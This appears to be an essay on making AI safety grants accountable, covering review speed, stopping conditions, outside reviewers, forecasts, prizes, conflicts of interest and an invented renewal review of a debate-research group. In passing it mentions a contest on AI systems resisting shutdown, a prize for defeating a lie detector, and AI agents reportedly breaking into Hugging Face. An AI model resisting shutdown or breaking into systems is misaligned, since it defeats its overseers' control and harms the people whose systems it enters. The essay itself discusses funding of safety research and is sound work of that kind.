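Resolution's discussion of debate suggests how a funder can keep a long bet accountable. Theorists may prove that honesty is the best strategy for two AI debaters, but training might never lead them to it. If training repeatedly failed to produce honest debaters in experiments and a theory explained why, other researchers could check the obstacle themselves. If three years of work produced no method and no such explanation, the cause could be the researchers, the theory or the problem, as with MIRI's failed 2017 project.

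### The dispute over speed

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The funder has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants that clearly meet its standard. It argues that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. It also says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact.

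The shortage of grant investigators seems real. A rough estimate from March 2026 found the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide investigating AI safety grants full-time. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker remembers the team rejecting promising proposals or leaving them in a queue because nobody had time to evaluate them. Extra approvers also don't necessarily add knowledge, since they usually know less about the subject than the investigator.

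Whether a slower process is better depends on whether the funder is short of money or staff. Suppose an investigator can make 12 grants a year with quick checks or 8 with thorough checks. If 40% of the quickly checked grants are good and 50% of the thoroughly checked ones are, quick checks produce 4.8 good grants a year and thorough checks produce 4. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should choose quick checks, while a funder short of money should choose thorough ones, because a larger share of its grants will be good. If thorough checks raised that share above 60%, they would be better in both cases.

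Scarce staff time is a much weaker reason to rush a very large grant than a smaller one. If a grantmaker is responsible for $30 million a year, three extra months of one person's work would delay about $7.5 million of other grants. That is less than 5% of what Resolution received, so the extra work would be worthwhile even if it made the grant only slightly more effective. Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviewers before it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and the Resolution grant is 320 times as large. Geoffrey Irving had a much stronger research record than MIRI did, so he may have needed less checking, and Coefficient Giving may have done a lot of checking in six weeks. Even so, the main reason for making this grant so quickly has to be urgency.

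Critics think that AI safety funders neglect established practice. One critic, whose policy group shut down after the main funders turned it down, looked up the staff of five funders in 2025. Almost all of their grantmaking experience came from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The rejection letters contained no scores and little explanation. The critic had run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew beforehand how many points they could earn for each result. Independent judges scored what staff couldn't count, and the organisers published the totals.

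The critic makes a good point that AI safety funders, unlike malaria funders, can't easily correct bad habits by watching results. Written criteria at least let others notice when a funder gives too much weight to something, such as how familiar an applicant is. The critic would also let staff overrule the scores if they explained why.

The critic had lost funding and was mostly complaining about policy grants. Points also work better for judging a shelter by its number of beds than for judging a theory of how neural networks learn, and researchers can optimize for points just as AI models optimize for rewards. But a funder can write down its reasoning without using points. It could ask every investigator to answer the same few questions on one page, including what would change their mind. This would take an hour or two, so it wouldn't slow Coefficient Giving down much.

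Another criticism is that grantmakers have too many roles. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that the process combines three distinct jobs, and describes an organisation, Atlas Computing, that wants people to work full-time on one of them, which is working out what the field needs. Separating roles would also help with accountability. Coefficient Giving is proud that its grantmakers encourage grantees to propose bigger plans. One example it gives is Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and recently won $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. This encouragement may be very useful, but an investigator who helped design a plan is no longer a neutral judge of it, so someone else should lead the review when the grant ends.

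### Stopping conditions

A stopping condition is a result, agreed on before the work starts, that would make the funder end the project. Agreeing on one takes a few days. It is easier to be honest then because nobody has spent years on the idea yet, and nobody's job depends on it.

The evidence for stopping conditions is mixed. They might have made the managers of the nuclear-powered aircraft explain each change of objective, but ARPA-E's directors, who set such conditions, still revise projects much more often than they end them. A condition can also turn out to be badly chosen, so it should require the funder to make a decision and give reasons, rather than end the grant automatically.

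Conditions suit individual lines of research better than whole organisations. Resolution plans to give its research directors a lot of control over their areas. Each director could name a result that would make them close their main project, and if they closed it, they could keep the budget for the next one. If directors lost the money along with the project, they would have a strong incentive to keep calling it promising.

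### Tranches that depend on learning

A funder can also hold back part of the money until a team has answered an important question. This saves money if the answer is discouraging, but it makes the team's future less certain.

Suppose a project costs $3 million a year for four years and has a 30% chance of being promising. Funding it throughout costs $12 million, or $40 million for each promising project completed. If the funder reviews the project after two years, stops funding it if it looks unpromising, and judges correctly 80% of the time, the average cost falls to $8.3 million and the cost per promising project to about $35 million. But if uncertainty about continued funding deters some good researchers and lowers the chance of a promising project to 25%, the cost per promising project rises to about $41 million, slightly more than without the review.

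Alignment groups face this danger because they compete with AI companies for staff. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but can't match the shares that companies offer. A funder can limit the harm by guaranteeing salaries for the whole term and holding back only the money for expansion or computing. Coefficient Giving divided its grant roughly this way. It could have made part of the $52 million conditional on a convincing answer, positive or negative, to whether training can lead AI debaters to play honestly.

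### Outside reviewers

Outside review is cheap compared with a large grant. Five reviewers who each worked for three weeks at $10,000 a week would cost $150,000, or about 0.1% of what Resolution received. It is harder to find reviewers who understand the work and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. In the Special Virus Cancer Program, for example, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work.

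A funder can recruit panel members from neighbouring subjects. A cryptographer, for example, can judge whether a proof about debate is correct and whether its assumptions look artificial, without a stake in alignment funding. The panel also needs someone who knows the field well, and that person will probably have worked with the grantee or a rival. The funder can let them explain the research to the other members without giving them a vote.

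Reviewers need time as well as independence, and a panel that returns each year has more time. They also need access to the research. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly unless a result could be dangerous, which should make it much easier to review than MIRI's private project was.

### Published reasons and forecasts

A funder can publish why it made a grant, what its main doubts were and what it expects to happen by certain dates. Open Philanthropy did some of this for MIRI, so outsiders can compare its later grants with the conditions it set in 2016. Coefficient Giving's post about Resolution gives the amount and purpose but no forecasts.

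Without forecasts, people tend to judge funders by their best-known successes. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers group 80,000 Hours, says that AI safety grants "are often hard to judge", but that much of the field's most influential work, including the "AI 2027" scenario, relies on philanthropy. That is a fair argument that grants can matter, but it doesn't show how many similar grants achieved nothing. Forecasts made when the grants were awarded would cover the failures too.

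Forecasts can also discourage researchers from overstating their progress. In reply to Braun's post praising ambitious work, Buck Shlegeris wished that interpretability researchers had been much more careful when claiming progress towards ambitious goals. A researcher who has to say how likely a result is within two years can't easily describe every outcome as progress.

Publishing a funder's doubts about a young group could make it harder for the group to hire or raise money elsewhere. The funder could instead share its doubts with the grantee at the start and publish them when the grant ends. If a third party kept a dated copy, nobody could rewrite the forecasts later.

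### Tapered exits

When funding ends suddenly, researchers may leave before they finish their papers or release their code. Reducing funding gradually, as HHMI does with two years of reduced support, gives them time to do both. A group that costs $3 million a year might get $1.5 million for a final year, on condition that it publishes what it learned.

Tapering a grant may lead to better decisions, because reviewers should find it easier to say no when they know it won't put people out of work next month, but no experiment shows that tapering leads to better research. It also uses money that could have started something new, so a funder should agree on the length of the taper in advance instead of extending it each time staff ask.

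How a funder exits matters most when a grantee has no other funder. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, so if it suddenly stopped funding, an organisation of dozens of people could close even if only some of its bets had failed. Resolution wants to raise money from several sources later.

### Prizes and payment afterwards

A funder who offers a prize pays only for a result that exists, and doesn't have to guess who will produce it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a very accurate watch, but he needed smaller grants during the decades he worked on it. One of his judges, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the moon. So even a prize with an unusually clear target didn't remove the need for earlier funding or neutral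 judges.

Prizes for alignment often lack a clear target. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the "shutdown problem", the problem of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Contestants submitted ideas, so the judges still had to decide which were promising, as they would with grant proposals.

A prize is more useful for attacking a precise claim. A funder could offer $100,000 for a counterexample to a group's main theorem, or for a way to defeat its lie detector. If there were a 30% chance that someone would succeed, the expected cost would be $30,000. AI agents have made it cheaper to search for such flaws, so the offer might attract many serious attempts. A prize would do less for slow work on new concepts, which few people can afford to do without a salary. Buying the credit for successful work afterwards, as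 Manifund tried on a small scale, has the same problem.

### A small field with rich neighbours

People in alignment research often move between giving money and receiving it. Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project, before he and some of that team started Resolution. Buck Shlegeris, whom UK AISI lists among the project's expert advisers, runs Redwood Research, which depends on grants. People with connections to a proposal often know the most about it, so a funder that excluded them all might have nobody left who understood it. The funder should publish the connections and keep people from voting on proposals from their colleagues, close friends, recent employers and direct competitors.

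AI companies have a more direct interest in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project, which may fund research that makes their products look unsafe. OpenAI says that no single organisation can make very powerful AI safe, and that it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading companies. A pooled fund makes it harder for a donor to influence which grants are chosen. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the project's money, and a government institute runs the selection.

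Support from a single company can shape research even if nobody interferes with the findings. Thinking Machines gives its grants as credits for its own service, for work on models whose weights anyone can download. Recipients therefore have a reason to study whatever that service makes easy. Resolution avoids company money for now, but it wants access to the most advanced models, which companies may withhold from groups without good enough security. A funder should ask both whether a company pays the grantee and whether it could punish the grantee by cutting off access.

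Grantees should also be free to publish findings that their funders dislike. A company may need a short time to fix a dangerous flaw before the details are published, but the contract should set a limit, such as 60 days, and give the company no right to delay other criticism.

Philanthropic money can depend on AI companies too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of these companies increasingly depends on their market value. Stan's example is Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds and which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO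 Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

Donors whose giving depends on a company's share price may hesitate to fund research that could lower it, and they may be unable to keep their promises if it falls. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft got an estimate of 10% from an AI model and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who finance several of the main funds, are also heavily exposed to AI.

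Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. But share prices can crash while research continues, and grantees would still have salaries to pay. A donor who promises $30 million over three years could sell enough shares at the start to cover the full amount. The donor would miss some of the gain if the shares rose, but the researchers could criticise the company without worrying about shrinking their own budget.

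Williams (2026) goes further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, calling for people outside the movement to take the lead. New leaders might be more willing to confront companies, but they would still need technical experts to judge research, and many of those experts have worked for the same companies. Lightcone Commons partly separates evaluators from funders by letting several funders use the same evaluators while keeping control of their own money. However, its funders commit nothing in advance, so a grantee can't count on them to be patient after an early failure. A funder that wanted both separation and patience could use the platform's evaluators but sign its own multi-year grants.

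### A renewal review for an invented theory group

Suppose a funder gave Northfield, an invented group of eight researchers, $6 million over two years to study whether debate would work in practice. The funder thought Northfield's approach had a 30% chance of being workable. The group chose its goals from the kinds of result that RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, counts as progress. These include precise definitions, results about what is impossible, and evidence that a guarantee still holds when people combine several systems.

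| What Northfield promised | What it had after two years |
| --- | --- |
| A way to measure how fragile a real argument is | A published measure that two other groups now use |
| A proof that training leads debaters to play honestly, or a counterexample | A counterexample in a simplified model of training |
| A test of the theory on small AI models | Training got stuck in 14 of 20 runs, and a proposed fix reduced this to 5 of 20 |
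| A guarantee for several systems working together | Nothing, because the group dropped this work after nine months |

In the counterexample, a debater that begins to attack its opponent's weakest points does so clumsily and loses, so training discourages the attacks before the debater gets good at them. The fix is to show the models examples of skilful attacks first. Northfield also tried this on a model four times as large, but the number of stuck runs fell only from 15 to 12 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

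The funder appoints a cryptographer, a researcher who doubts that debate will ever work, and an engineer who trains large models. A debate specialist who once wrote a paper with Northfield's director advises them but doesn't vote. All four spend eight days on the review at $1,500 a day each, so the panel costs $48,000, or 0.8% of the grant. A staff member who had no part in the original decision leads the panel.

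The cryptographer asks whether the counterexample depends on an unrealistic assumption. The counterexample simplifies how training works, but the experiments showed the same failure, so the panel accepts that the obstacle is real. The sceptic asks why another fix would be worth trying if this one failed, and Northfield has no good answer yet. The engineer asks whether anyone else would run the larger test soon. Two companies could, but neither plans to publish the result. The panel also asks why the funder heard about the abandoned fourth goal only at renewal. Dropping the goal was sensible, since there was no guarantee to extend, but Northfield should have reported the change at the time.

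The panel then returns to the forecasts the funder made at the start, a 60% chance of a proof within two years if the approach was workable and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Because no proof has appeared, the chance that the approach is workable falls from 30% to 16%. The panel judges that the successful fix on small models was twice as likely if the approach is workable as if it isn't, which raises the chance to 28%. The funder's estimate has hardly changed in two years, but the funder now knows which experiment to pay for next.

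That experiment would repeat the test on the larger model with 100 runs of each version, taking six months and costing $600,000. The panel thinks the fix has an 80% chance of clearly helping if the approach is workable and a 20% chance if it isn't. A clear improvement would therefore raise the chance that the approach is workable to 60%, and the lack of one would lower it to 9%.

| Evidence at the review | Decision |
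| --- | --- |
| The fix clearly works on larger models, and another group has reproduced the result | Growth: $5 million a year for three years, with money for much larger tests |
| The obstacle is real, but nobody knows whether the fix works on larger models | A changed plan: $3 million for one year, including the $600,000 test |
| The fix fails on larger models, and the group has no convincing alternative | A tapered end: $1.5 million over a final year |

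The funder chooses the changed plan for Northfield. It guarantees salaries for the year and drops the goal about several systems. It also states in writing that if the test fails, it will taper off the grant unless the group can explain the failure and propose a fix that should work if the explanation is right. The sceptic would have ended the grant now, and the funder publishes that opinion with its decision. If the test fails, Northfield will spend part of its last year releasing the code and data behind its counterexample, which the next team to work on debate will need.
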